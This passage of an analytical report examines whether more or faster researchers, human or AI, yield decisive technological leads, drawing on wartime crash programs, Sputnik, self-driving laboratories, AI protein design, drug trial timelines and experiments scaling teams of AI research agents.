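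Even a real surprise tends to lose its value quickly. In *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz (2024) draws on Handel's work to argue that a surprise attack lets the attacker act for a while as if there were no opponent, but that an ordinary contest of strength resumes once the surprise fades. In *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting*, Cancian (2018) reaches a similar view of new technology. Germany's first use of poison gas in the First World War had only local effects, because its army was not ready to exploit them before its enemies found countermeasures. The Japanese Zero fighter gave Japan command of the air for about a year. Cancian concludes that technological surprise does not decide wars between great powers, though he considers nuclear weapons the one exception.

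### Programs that failed or did not pay

Radar and the atomic bomb are famous because they worked, but other crash programs disappointed the governments that paid for them.

Germany's V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, was a major technical achievement but a poor weapon. Estimates of the programme's cost range from about $500 million to $2 billion in wartime dollars, and the higher figure is roughly what the Manhattan Project cost. Germany fired more than 3,000 V-2s from September 1944, mostly at London and Antwerp. Each carried about a ton of explosives and was too inaccurate to aim at much smaller than a large city. Together they carried about as much as Allied bombers could drop in one or two very large raids. They killed several thousand people, but an even larger number of prisoners died in the forced labour that produced them.

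Germany was years ahead with the V-2, which the Allies could not stop in flight, but it gained almost nothing from the weapon. The Allies did have an effective defence against the V-1, a slower flying bomb that Germany introduced in June 1944. They combined the SCR-584 radar, already in use, with an electronic gun-aiming computer and shells that exploded near their target. On the last day of the main assault, guns shot down 68 of the 104 bombs detected. Judkins reports that guns were useless against the V-2, which flew faster than sound, and that the Allies could only trace its path back to the launch site and send aircraft to bomb it. The missile became decisive only later, when other countries could combine it with nuclear warheads.

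The United States made a different kind of mistake when it spent nearly 15 years and about $1 billion trying to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft. From 1946 the Air Force wanted a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat in ground tests. A bomber also carried a working reactor on test flights, but its engines burned ordinary fuel. Engineers never found a good way to shield the crew without making the aircraft too heavy, and ballistic missiles and refuelling in flight removed most of the need for it. In 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was already flying such a bomber. President Kennedy cancelled the program in March 1961 and told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote possibility.

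More researchers might have discovered sooner that the nuclear aircraft was a bad idea, which would have been valuable. They would not have helped with the V-2, because its designers solved their technical problem but the German leadership had chosen the wrong weapon to build. A quantitative advantage lets a government pursue more projects and so withstand more such mistakes, but each project that needs factories still uses up scarce labour and materials.

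### How often technology jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technological progress, such as building height and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, rather than starting from famous inventions. In this investigation, which AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* introduces, the group extended each measure's past trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new development had delivered at once. It counted a jump of at least 100 years as large, and called a jump "robust" if it clearly lay outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

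Ten events produced large, robust jumps. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the atomic bomb and the intercontinental ballistic missile. Five more produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, and another 48 departed from trends too irregular to judge. On average, each measure had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the measures hoping to find jumps.

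The atomic bomb was among the most extreme cases. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, writes that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 five million times. AI Impacts estimates that the first jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it found no clear jump in how much explosive power a dollar could buy, so the result depends heavily on the measure used.

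A technological jump isn't always useful, either. In 1918, Germany shelled Paris with the Paris Gun, which fired shells about 25 times as high as any earlier weapon on record but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship several times as large as any before it, lost money for years.

Careful observers could have foreseen some jumps. A missile has to fly very fast to cross an ocean at all, so rockets could improve steadily for years without affecting the record time for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic, and then beat it by an enormous margin. Anyone who followed rockets separately from aircraft could have seen this coming. Fast research could cause more surprises of this kind by shortening the time between the first visible progress and the point where the new technology overtakes the old.

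### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Lehman (2016) points out in *"Sputnik-like" Events* that experts expected the launch and that the satellite had no immediate military use. The Soviet government had announced that it would try. But the American government had encouraged the public to expect the United States to be first, and the first American attempt, in December, exploded on the launch pad.

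The United States put its first satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. It could respond this quickly only because the Army had quietly kept its launch program going after Washington ordered it to stop. The Soviet Union still had more powerful rockets. Its second satellite weighed 1,121 pounds, while the first American one weighed 31.

The American response to Sputnik was much larger than the Soviet lead. The government founded the space agency NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and raised the National Science Foundation's budget by 271 percent in one year. The Navy had missile submarines on patrol in 1960 instead of about 1965, partly because builders cut an unfinished attack submarine in two and inserted a section for missiles. American astronauts landed on the Moon twelve years after Sputnik.

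Sputnik was nevertheless dangerous. Lehman argues that it gave Soviet leaders more confidence and may have made the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 more likely. American fears of a "missile gap" helped drive the largest nuclear build-up in history. A small lead can therefore endanger both sides if they misjudge what it means, even when the side ahead could not use it to win a war.

### What case histories can establish

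A single case can refute a general claim. The atomic bomb shows that a dangerous lead doesn't require better-than-human researchers, and the V-2 shows that a long lead in an unstoppable weapon isn't necessarily valuable. But a handful of famous programs can't be used to estimate the odds that the next one will succeed, because fewer books are written about failed programs, and some of the secret ones probably left no record.

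Using weapons as examples may also mislead. OpenAI argues in a document on international security that general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. The marine chronometer, for instance, let merchant ships work out their longitude and also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

These histories also cannot isolate the effect of adding researchers. Wartime governments increased researchers, money, factories and urgency at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the Radiation Laboratory's output came from having 1,200 scientists and engineers instead of 300. Historians can compare countries that started with similar technology, as Britain and Germany did in radar, but those countries also differed in their geography, commanders and war plans.

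The largest gap in this record is that researchers on both sides of every race thought at the same pace, so it cannot show how long an opponent could keep adapting to a rival whose researchers worked fifty times faster. The record is more informative about the later stages, when factories had to make the equipment and crews had to learn to use it. Those stages took more than half of the SCR-584's three years, and they would limit a faster rival too unless it had also automated them.

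## Self-driving laboratories

Engineers have already begun to automate some kinds of physical work, including laboratory research. Benchmarks of self-driving laboratories, where robots often work day and night, give some idea of how much automation can speed up research that still has to wait for chemical and biological processes.

### How the loop works

Suppose a chemist wants the mix of ingredients and temperature that gives the highest yield. The robots try a few mixes, and software fits a statistical model to the results. For every untried mix, the model gives a predicted yield and a margin of uncertainty. The software adds the two together and picks the mix with the highest total. If mix A has a predicted yield of 70 percent, give or take 2, and mix B has 62 percent, give or take 12, the totals are 72 and 74, so the robots try B. B will probably yield less than A, but it has a better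 chance of yielding well over 70 percent. The robots measure the yield, the software updates the model, and the loop starts again. This method, called Bayesian optimisation, is by far the most common in the field.

*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two measures of how much the loop improves on a reference method. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the loop needs. The enhancement factor is the loop's best result after a given number of experiments, divided by the reference method's best result after the same number.

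For example, if random trials first reach a yield of 80 percent at the 60th experiment and the loop first reaches it at the 10th, the acceleration factor is 60/10, or 6. If the best of the first ten random trials yielded 50 percent, the enhancement factor after ten experiments is 80/50, or 1.6.

The enhancement factor cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the median result. If the best possible yield is 90 percent and the median is 45 percent, the limit is 2. The acceleration factor has no such limit, so it is more useful for comparing different fields.

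### What the benchmarks compare

Adesiji and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers for the term "self-driving lab" and found 111 studies, of which only about 40 percent compared their method with another. The review covers 42 studies with 63 benchmarks, whose acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Laboratories with disappointing results may have been less likely to publish a comparison, so the typical gain could be smaller.

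The review finds that the acceleration factor tends to rise with the number of variables, because random trials do especially badly when there are many possible combinations. But grouping the 33 factors that it lists shows that the pattern is loose:

| Number of variables | Factors listed | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.3 to 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 | 1.4 to 100 |
| 5 or 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 to 61 |
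| 7 to 10 | 6 | 9 | 3 to 37.5 |

The choice of reference method matters more. Nineteen of the 33 factors compare the loop with random trials, which no competent chemist would rely on. Six compare it with evenly spread trials, and six with a different learning algorithm. Only two involve people, and both are 1.3. One comes from a simulated search for the best temperature, in which experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. The other is listed as a comparison between people and random search, so it doesn't test a learning algorithm.

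In the review's best comparison with people, 50 expert chemists and an optimisation program each tried to find the best conditions for the same reaction, which had ten variables. The chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, with yields 15 percent higher. By the 15th experiment the program was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The comparison does not include an acceleration factor.

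The program's advantage probably wasn't qualitative. The organisers knew the right answer because robots had already run the experiments and stored the results. Given enough trials, the chemists would have found it too. The program needed fewer trials because it could include every earlier result in its calculations, and the chemists could have used the same program.

### Experiments and calendar time

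An acceleration factor of 6 means that the loop needs a sixth as many experiments, not necessarily a sixth of the time. If each experiment takes a day, a chemist who can run 60 random trials side by side finishes in one day, while a loop that runs its ten experiments one after another takes ten. The loop uses less material but takes longer, because choosing each experiment from earlier results adds serial depth. Laboratories therefore usually let the software choose a batch of experiments at once, which is faster but loses some of the learning between experiments.

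The factor also leaves out the work of building the laboratory and deciding which ingredients and temperatures to consider, as Adesiji and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only the search, so a whole project speeds up by less. If experiments take up half of a year-long project and the loop cuts that time to a sixth, the project still takes seven months, making it 1.7 times as fast.

Robots can also run more experiments per day. In 2025, engineers at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that makes tiny crystals in a flowing liquid. Earlier systems of this type set the conditions, waited for the reaction to finish and took a measurement. The new one changes the conditions and takes measurements continuously, which yields at least ten times as much data in the same period. However, neighbouring measurements are similar, so the data may not be ten times as informative.

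The benchmarks suggest that a laboratory with enough robots could do without clever software in small searches. Adesiji and colleagues find that the enhancement factor peaks after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declines, because a laboratory that will test most of the possibilities anyway gains little from testing them in a good order. But with ten possible settings for each variable, six variables give a million combinations and ten variables give ten billion. One large automated campaign, whose results appeared in February 2026, tested about 30,000 combinations in six months. At that pace, testing a million would take about 17 years, and testing ten billion would take about 170,000. Larger searches therefore depend on choosing experiments well, though good statistics can be enough for that.

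### The A-Lab

The best-known self-driving laboratory is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Researchers give the A-Lab a list of compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable. Software suggests up to five recipes for each, based on published recipes for similar compounds. Robots then mix the ingredients, heat them in one of four furnaces and grind up the product. An instrument measures how the powder scatters X-rays, which depends on the arrangement of its atoms, and AI models use the pattern to estimate what the powder contains. If less than half of it is the intended compound, the software designs another recipe using what it has learned about the intermediate reactions.

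In November 2023 the team reported that the A-Lab had run for 17 days and made 41 novel compounds out of 58 attempted. It carried out about 21 experiments a day.

Soon afterwards Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, pointed out serious problems on social media. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then concluded in a longer critique that the A-Lab had probably discovered no new materials. As Chemistry World (2024) reports, they had two main objections.

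One objection was that the predictions ignored disorder. In many real crystals, two kinds of atom occupy the same set of positions at random. The calculations behind the A-Lab's list always gave each kind its own fixed positions, because that is much easier to compute. Palgrave said that two thirds of the predicted compounds were just ordered versions of known disordered ones. The other objection was that the AI had analysed the X-ray patterns at what Palgrave called "completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, one of the team's leaders, replied that a human could certainly do a better analysis, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

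In January 2026 *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski and colleagues, who had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. Reviewers had checked the new analysis. The team removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. Of the 40 remaining successes, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, so the count is now 36 out of 57. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. In the corrected paper, they acknowledge that other researchers had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

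The correction changes little about the A-Lab's reported speed. Making two intended compounds a day with little human help is impressive, even if chemists had made many of them before. But the correction removes the evidence that the A-Lab discovered anything. The learning loop's contribution is also less clear, since 30 of the 36 compounds came from recipes based on the literature and the loop found working recipes for the other six.

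Speed also made the furnace results worse. The A-Lab heated each sample for only four hours, and many of its products contained a lot of unwanted material, probably because the reactions had not finished. Slow reactions also caused 11 of its 17 failures. When the researchers reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more of the targets.

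### Checking results at speed

The A-Lab ran for 17 days, but more than two years passed between the original paper and the correction. Much of that delay came from academic publishing, and Palgrave saw within days that something was wrong. Still, a laboratory that produces results faster than experts can check them accumulates doubtful ones. If a tenth of its successes are inconclusive, as in the A-Lab's case, a list of 10,000 new compounds contains 1,000 unreliable entries that nobody has identified.

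Running more copies of the A-Lab would only have repeated its mistake about disorder, because the mistake was built into the calculations. A government that built such a system in secret would have no outside chemists to point out false results, and it could even fall behind if it based further work on them.

A workforce of expert-level AI researchers might not fail the way the A-Lab did. The A-Lab's analysis was far below expert level, and Palgrave, a good expert, noticed the problem quickly. Thousands of AI systems as competent as he is could check each result as it came in.

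Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at such analysis. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which the company's AI model Claude received a contract laboratory's raw measurements of a chemical. Claude worked out that the sample was 96.4 percent pure, while the laboratory had found 96.33 percent. It also caught its own mistake in concluding that four signals had disappeared after a follow-up test, when only two had.

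This was a single routine sample, and much of the time saved came from having an analyst that was always available. Claude took 23 minutes to process one of the two sets of measurements, a type that usually takes the laboratory's staff about two minutes of hands-on work. But the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, because samples wait their turn and staff have other things to do.

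### GPT-5 in charge of a robotic laboratory

Bayesian optimisation can only search the options people give it. A language model can also suggest new ingredients and explain why they might help. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to find a cheaper way to make a standard fluorescent protein using the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells.

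Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed 29,527 different reaction mixtures. The best one produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, and made 27 percent more of it per litre. GPT-5 had also suggested several useful ingredients, including some that were critical to the previous record, before anyone showed it the paper reporting that record.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Between the third and fourth rounds, Ginkgo's staff changed the DNA and improved the way they prepared the bacterial extract. They then gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper with the previous record. Results improved sharply in the next round, but all these changes had happened together. No human team ran the same campaign for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much GPT-5 sped up the work.

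The campaign is more informative about delays. Each reaction needs about 20 hours, so six rounds in a row could take as little as five days, but the campaign took six months. The robots had to process 480 plates, each with hundreds of tiny wells. People also had to prepare and load materials, buy the ingredients GPT-5 had specified, and fix solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately. The team could not buy most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested. More robots and a larger stock of ingredients would have saved far more time than a faster model.

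### Protein design

Many modern medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body. Designing a small protein that attaches to a chosen target has usually taken a specialist weeks or months. Anthropic gave two versions of Claude 24 to 48 hours to do it, with published design software and plenty of computing power but no human guidance on the designs. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27 percent) attached to their targets, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic considers typical. Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. Adaptyv Bio, one of the testing companies, did not know which version had produced which design.

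Testing Claude's protein designs took much longer than creating them. Twist Bioscience tested 1,260 designs in just under three weeks, according to its *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*. Suppose a specialist takes four weeks to design candidates for one target, and testing takes three. If Claude does the design work in two days instead, the total falls from 49 days to 23, so the work goes about twice as fast. Even instant design would save only two more days.

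The gain from parallel work is much larger. A specialist who handled 15 targets one at a time would need more than a year for the designs alone, while Claude covered them all within days. The testing companies could also handle all the designs together. A company that wants a hundred different binders may therefore gain far more than the factor of two it would gain on a single binder.

In November 2026 OpenAI tried a different approach, described in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Its GPT-6.2 model worked out the shapes of new proteins through reasoning and ordinary code instead of running specialised design software. Specialised models still supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11 percent) attached to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes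 in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) that this is below the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program, although the two tests used different sets of targets.

A lower success rate matters less when testing is cheap. If designs succeed or fail independently, a laboratory that wants a 90 percent chance of at least one success must test 20 designs when 11 percent work, and eight when 27 percent work. It can therefore make up for the lower rate by testing two and a half times as many designs. Rosetta Commons' *Next Generation Generative Model Unlocks de novo Designs at Scale* (2026) describes a much larger project, which tested more than a million designs against 127 targets and found binders for 86 of them.

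But designs for the same target often fail together. None of Claude's 90 designs for a bacterial protein with a smooth, flexible surface clearly worked. If each had had an independent 27 percent chance of working, 90 failures would have been practically impossible. The million-design project found no working design for 41 of its targets, even with several thousand designs per target. Some problems need a better idea, or at least a different method, rather than more tests of the same designs.

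### From a molecule to a medicine

To become a drug, a protein that attaches to its target must also have the right effect, avoid interfering with other proteins, survive in the body and be safe.

The drug rentosertib shows how long the later steps take. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine found the drug with the help of generative AI, and in September 2026 gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company says this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug found with generative AI.

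The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China and measure how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. Recruiting at many hospitals in parallel shortens the time needed to find patients. It can't shorten the 52 weeks, because the trial has to show that the drug slows a disease that already progresses slowly. A thousand times as many researchers would not change that unless they found an early sign in the blood or lungs that reliably predicted the outcome, and regulators accepted it.

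Suppose discovering a drug and testing it in animals takes four years, and human trials and approval take another eight. If AI cut the first part to a month, the whole process would still take a little over eight years, about two thirds as long as before. The number of candidates could grow by a much larger factor. Companies would then compete for patients and hospitals, and choosing which candidates to test in people would matter more.

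### Materials, drugs and weapons

These results suggest that speed and parallelism help laboratory science most when tests are quick, cheap, small and reliable. Searches for catalysts, coatings and battery ingredients often meet these conditions. An actor with many robots and good software could plausibly do years of such searching in months. But a new battery still has to survive years of use, and manufacturers have to learn to make it.

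Self-driving laboratories help much more in the early stages of drug development than in the late ones. A company could build a large lead in promising molecules and still have no additional medicines to sell for years. Its rivals would have plenty of warning, because it would have to register its trials and recruit patients in public.

A weapons program can skip the safety trials that make medicine slow, but it still needs production and testing, and none of the public benchmarks measures how much automation would shorten these. Anthropic warns that the research abilities it tested could also help people develop biological weapons, and in August 2026 it was blocking life science research tasks in its most capable model. Outside testers have similar concerns about other companies' models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the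 OpenAI model beat every model it had previously tested on three of four benchmarks of biological knowledge and did very well at running protein design software.

Self-driving laboratories may also favour attackers over defenders in biology. Defending against a new disease often requires a drug or vaccine, which has to go through trials that an attacker doesn't need. Governments can shorten trials in an emergency, as they did for the first COVID-19 vaccines, which reached the public within a year of the virus's genome being published. Even so, speeding up only the laboratory stage would accelerate a larger share of the attacker's work than of the defender's.

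So far, though, little about these methods is exclusive. Anthropic published its instructions to Claude along with all its data, the design software is free, and the testing companies work for paying customers. To gain a lead, an actor would need something that rivals could not easily rent or download, such as many more robots or a better model that it kept private. That many robots would also be harder to hide than software.

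## Teams of AI agents doing AI research

AI research can be done on computers, without laboratory experiments, so a company can multiply its researchers more easily than in most sciences. Experimenters can also keep the AI model fixed and change only the number of copies, which was never possible in past crash programs. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026 with teams of AI agents, which are programs that plan their own steps, write and run code, and respond to the results.

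### From one agent to eight

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a set of data. Each agent has its own graphics chip. A coordinating program keeps every solution so far in a shared database. Whenever an agent is free, the program gives it a promising earlier solution to improve, or sometimes two to combine, and then scores the result against answers the agents can't see. No agent waits for another, so eight agents run about eight times as many experiments as one in the same time.

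The results below are average percentile ranks. A rank of 70 means the solution beat 70 percent of the human entries. The standard errors are mostly between 3 and 4 points.

| Workers | Model | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.0 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.0 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.0 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without sharing | Gemini 3.0 | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
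| 8 | Gemini 3.1 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Four workers achieved in three hours what took one worker a day. Quadrupling the number of workers made the work eight times faster, probably because a single worker tends to get stuck on one approach. But adding four more workers made almost no difference after the first few hours. Eight workers who could not see one another's solutions improved quickly at first, then ended up about where a single worker did after three days.

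Replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 added almost ten points after 24 hours. Doubling the team to eight agents had added less than one point. With Gemini 3.1, tripling the time to 72 hours added only 1.6 points, although gains near the top are harder because the remaining human competitors are better.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the Gemini 3.0 results, in which P is the percentile rank, N the number of workers and t the time in hours:

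P = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1)

The quantity g combines the effects of time and team size, and the first part of the formula converts it to a rank between 0 and 100. With base-10 logarithms, eight workers and 24 hours give a g of about 2.8 and a predicted rank of 74, close to the 71.8 observed. Because g depends on the logarithm of team size, each tenfold increase in workers adds roughly the same amount to it. A thousand workers would reach a rank of about 87 in a day, 13 points above the prediction for eight workers, at 125 times the cost.

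That last figure is a long extrapolation from teams of one to eight. The formula also assumes that enough workers would achieve a perfect rank, so it can't show whether adding workers eventually stops helping. A more modest implication of the formula is that a team with four times as many chip-hours should use them on about twice as many workers for twice as long, since neither workers nor time can fully replace the other.

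Every additional worker in this experiment came with another chip. A company that multiplies its AI researchers without buying chips would have to divide the same number of experiments among more researchers, and this experiment doesn't measure how much the extra researchers would help.

### Why progress stalls

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four agents that worked separately and had about a quarter of the single agent's budget each. On a programming contest problem, the four agents' best score averaged 21 percent higher than the single agent's. They also did better on another optimisation problem and on making a program run faster on a simulated chip. On the fourth task, improving a script that trains a small language model in five minutes, they did no better than the single agent.

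A team of agents that only matches a single agent at equal cost is still useful to someone in a hurry. If the agents run in parallel and each spends money at the same steady rate, four of them reach the same result in about a quarter of the time one would take.

Both arrangements eventually stalled. In the second half of the budget, the separate agents improved their contest score by only 1.2 percent. Tan and colleagues found that agents become more cautious as their record of past attempts grows. In teams that could see one another's solutions, the typical edit shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30, and the agents did about a quarter as much reasoning before each edit.

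The remedy was to delete everything except the best solution so far and start again with fresh agents. Starting from the same stalled state, a team that kept its history improved by 1.4 percent over its next 30 attempts per agent, while a team that discarded it improved by 9.2 percent and spent less. Results varied widely between runs, but 32 of the 36 restarts in the main experiment produced a new best solution within the next round.

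Researchers who forget nothing may not have an advantage. Today's agents seem to be held back by remembering their own failures, although better ones might learn to ignore them.

### How many copies add something new

In experiments from the 1880s, which he published in 1913, the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that people pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar loss when copies of a language model answer questions together. They borrow a formula from survey statistics:

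effective number of agents = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Rho (ρ) measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.57, thirty agents count as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more agents can never raise that above 1/0.57, or about 1.8.

That was roughly the result when agents debated difficult arithmetic problems and saw one another's answers. On multiple-choice questions, the limit was about 1.2. When the agents rechecked their arithmetic alone instead, ρ fell as the team grew, and thirty agents counted as about six. If the same trend continued far beyond thirty, a thousand agents would count as about 17 and a million as about 96.

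Mixing models from three different developers raised the limit for teams debating arithmetic problems from about 1.8 to 2.9. This supports Trammell's worry about copies that think alike, but also suggests that using different models could partly solve the problem.

Agents can agree because they are all right, so these figures do not mean that 29 of 30 AI researchers would be useless. One small reasoning model answered 87 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly on its own, so five debating copies of it gave almost identical answers. The questions also took one short answer each, whereas researchers run experiments, and different results can send even identical researchers in different directions.

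Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* that extra agents can make answers worse. In one of their abstract algebra tests, two agents got 31 of 51 answers right, four got 37, and eight got 33. The 51 answers came from only 17 questions, each asked three times, so these differences could easily be due to chance. But the same rise and fall appeared with several large models and subjects.

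### A hundred agents, arranged in three ways

The largest of these experiments used up to 100 agents at once. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered 12 tasks, including making chip software faster, writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and exploiting a known flaw in a web browser. The agents were based on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and worked for 12 hours. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

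Wang and colleagues compared 100 AI agents working alone with ten teams of ten and, on four of the 12 tasks, with a single team of 100. Members of a team shared a forum where they posted what they tried and how it scored. The ten teams beat the separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27 percent higher on average. They also beat the single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on the four tasks where it was tried. On all four, the team of 100 did worse than a team of 64.

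A little statistics explains why. If attempts have an average score of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and the scores follow a bell curve, the best of N independent attempts is on average:

μ + σ · a(N)

The factor a(N) grows slowly, from about 1.5 for ten attempts to 2.5 for a hundred, 3.2 for a thousand and 3.9 for ten thousand. Agents working alone make the most attempts, but their average result is low. A single big team makes only one attempt, so there are no others to choose from. Ten small teams have a much higher average than agents working alone and still have ten chances of an unusually good result.

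On one machine-learning task, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten averaged 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts about 82 points for the best of 100 lone agents and 92 for the best of ten teams, which also use 100 agents in total. It would take roughly 1,700 lone agents to match the best of the ten teams, so working together helped about as much as having seventeen times as many agents. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is only an approximation and fits some of the other tasks badly.

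The forum helped because agents copied good solutions quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. In a large team, the same copying makes the agents converge on one approach too early. The forum may also have held back the largest teams, because its index listed only the newest and unread posts.

Adding a second agent helped more than giving one agent more time. On the machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, at the same cost as one working for twelve, gained 5.4 points. If an agent stops improving after six hours, doubling its speed would make it plateau after three hours but would not raise its score much.

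Using more agents sometimes made up for a weaker model. A team of ten small-model agents cost about as much as one or two agents based on GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. With equal budgets, the small-model teams won on four of eight tasks. On the mathematical proof, eight teams of ten scored 52.0, while five of the stronger agents scored 47.9.

How a team organises its work matters as much as its size. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager who assigned the work and collected the reports, the teams did worse than agents working alone on all three tasks for which the paper gives details. Workers had to wait for the manager and could not learn from each other directly.

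In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had more success with a leader. Each of their four agents works on the whole task with its own specialty, while the leader gives advice and decides which findings to pass on. They compared this arrangement with two simpler ones by having agents write programs for graphics chips, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that only shared their findings produced faster programs than separate agents in five of seven comparisons, and slower ones in the other two. The full arrangement produced the fastest program in all seven, with running times 2 to 28 percent shorter than those of the separate agents' programs.

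Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs or give each arrangement the same amount of computing, so some of these differences may be due to luck or extra computing. The gap between the models was much clearer. Four Astra agents that shared nothing with each other beat the best-organised Luna team on every task, and on one task no Luna team produced a working program.

### From scored tasks to open problems

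In all these research experiments, a program can score how good a solution is in minutes or hours, so failed attempts do little harm. If 99 of 100 agents fail, the scorer still picks out the one that succeeded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without such a scorer, choosing the best team would become a separate problem. A company looking for a new way to train AI models may not know for months whether an idea was good, so if its agents produced a thousand reports, someone would have to judge them all.

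In the Kaggle experiment, reliable scoring helped more than additional agents did. In one version, the agents tested and scored their own solutions. Eight of them reached a rank of 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as one agent with the hidden scorer, and made no further progress in the next two days. Small errors and lucky test results had misdirected the search.

The tasks may also make large teams look worse than they are. Each task was small enough for one agent to attempt in a day, so a hundred agents soon ran out of different things to try. An AI company has thousands of separate questions about data, algorithms and software, and would spread its agents across them. Adding agents should help more when the work divides naturally, provided the improvements can be combined.

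On the other hand, people had already solved many of these problems. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that winning Kaggle solutions are often public, so a longer search may simply raise the chance that the model recalls one from its training. Recall would not help in this way on an open problem, because there is no known solution to remember.

None of the experiments tests speed by itself. Researchers would have to run the same model at several speeds while the experiments it runs took the same amount of time. Results from teams of up to 100 agents also can't show how thousands would perform, because the power law and the logarithm discussed earlier look almost the same over a small range of team sizes.

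The best-supported conclusion is that a few agents that share their results can make some research several times faster, but that putting more of them on the same small task soon adds little benefit. A large company could still gain a lot by forming many such teams, and whether the gain is fivefold or a hundredfold depends on how it divides the work and judges the results.

### The record inside AI companies

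AI companies already use far more agents than these experiments did, but outsiders see only fragments of the results. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

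Research does not necessarily speed up as much as code output does. Anthropic reports that its staff now add eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes* (2026), a collection of short research updates, Thomas Kwa uses standard economic assumptions to infer from this only that coding agents alone plausibly make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

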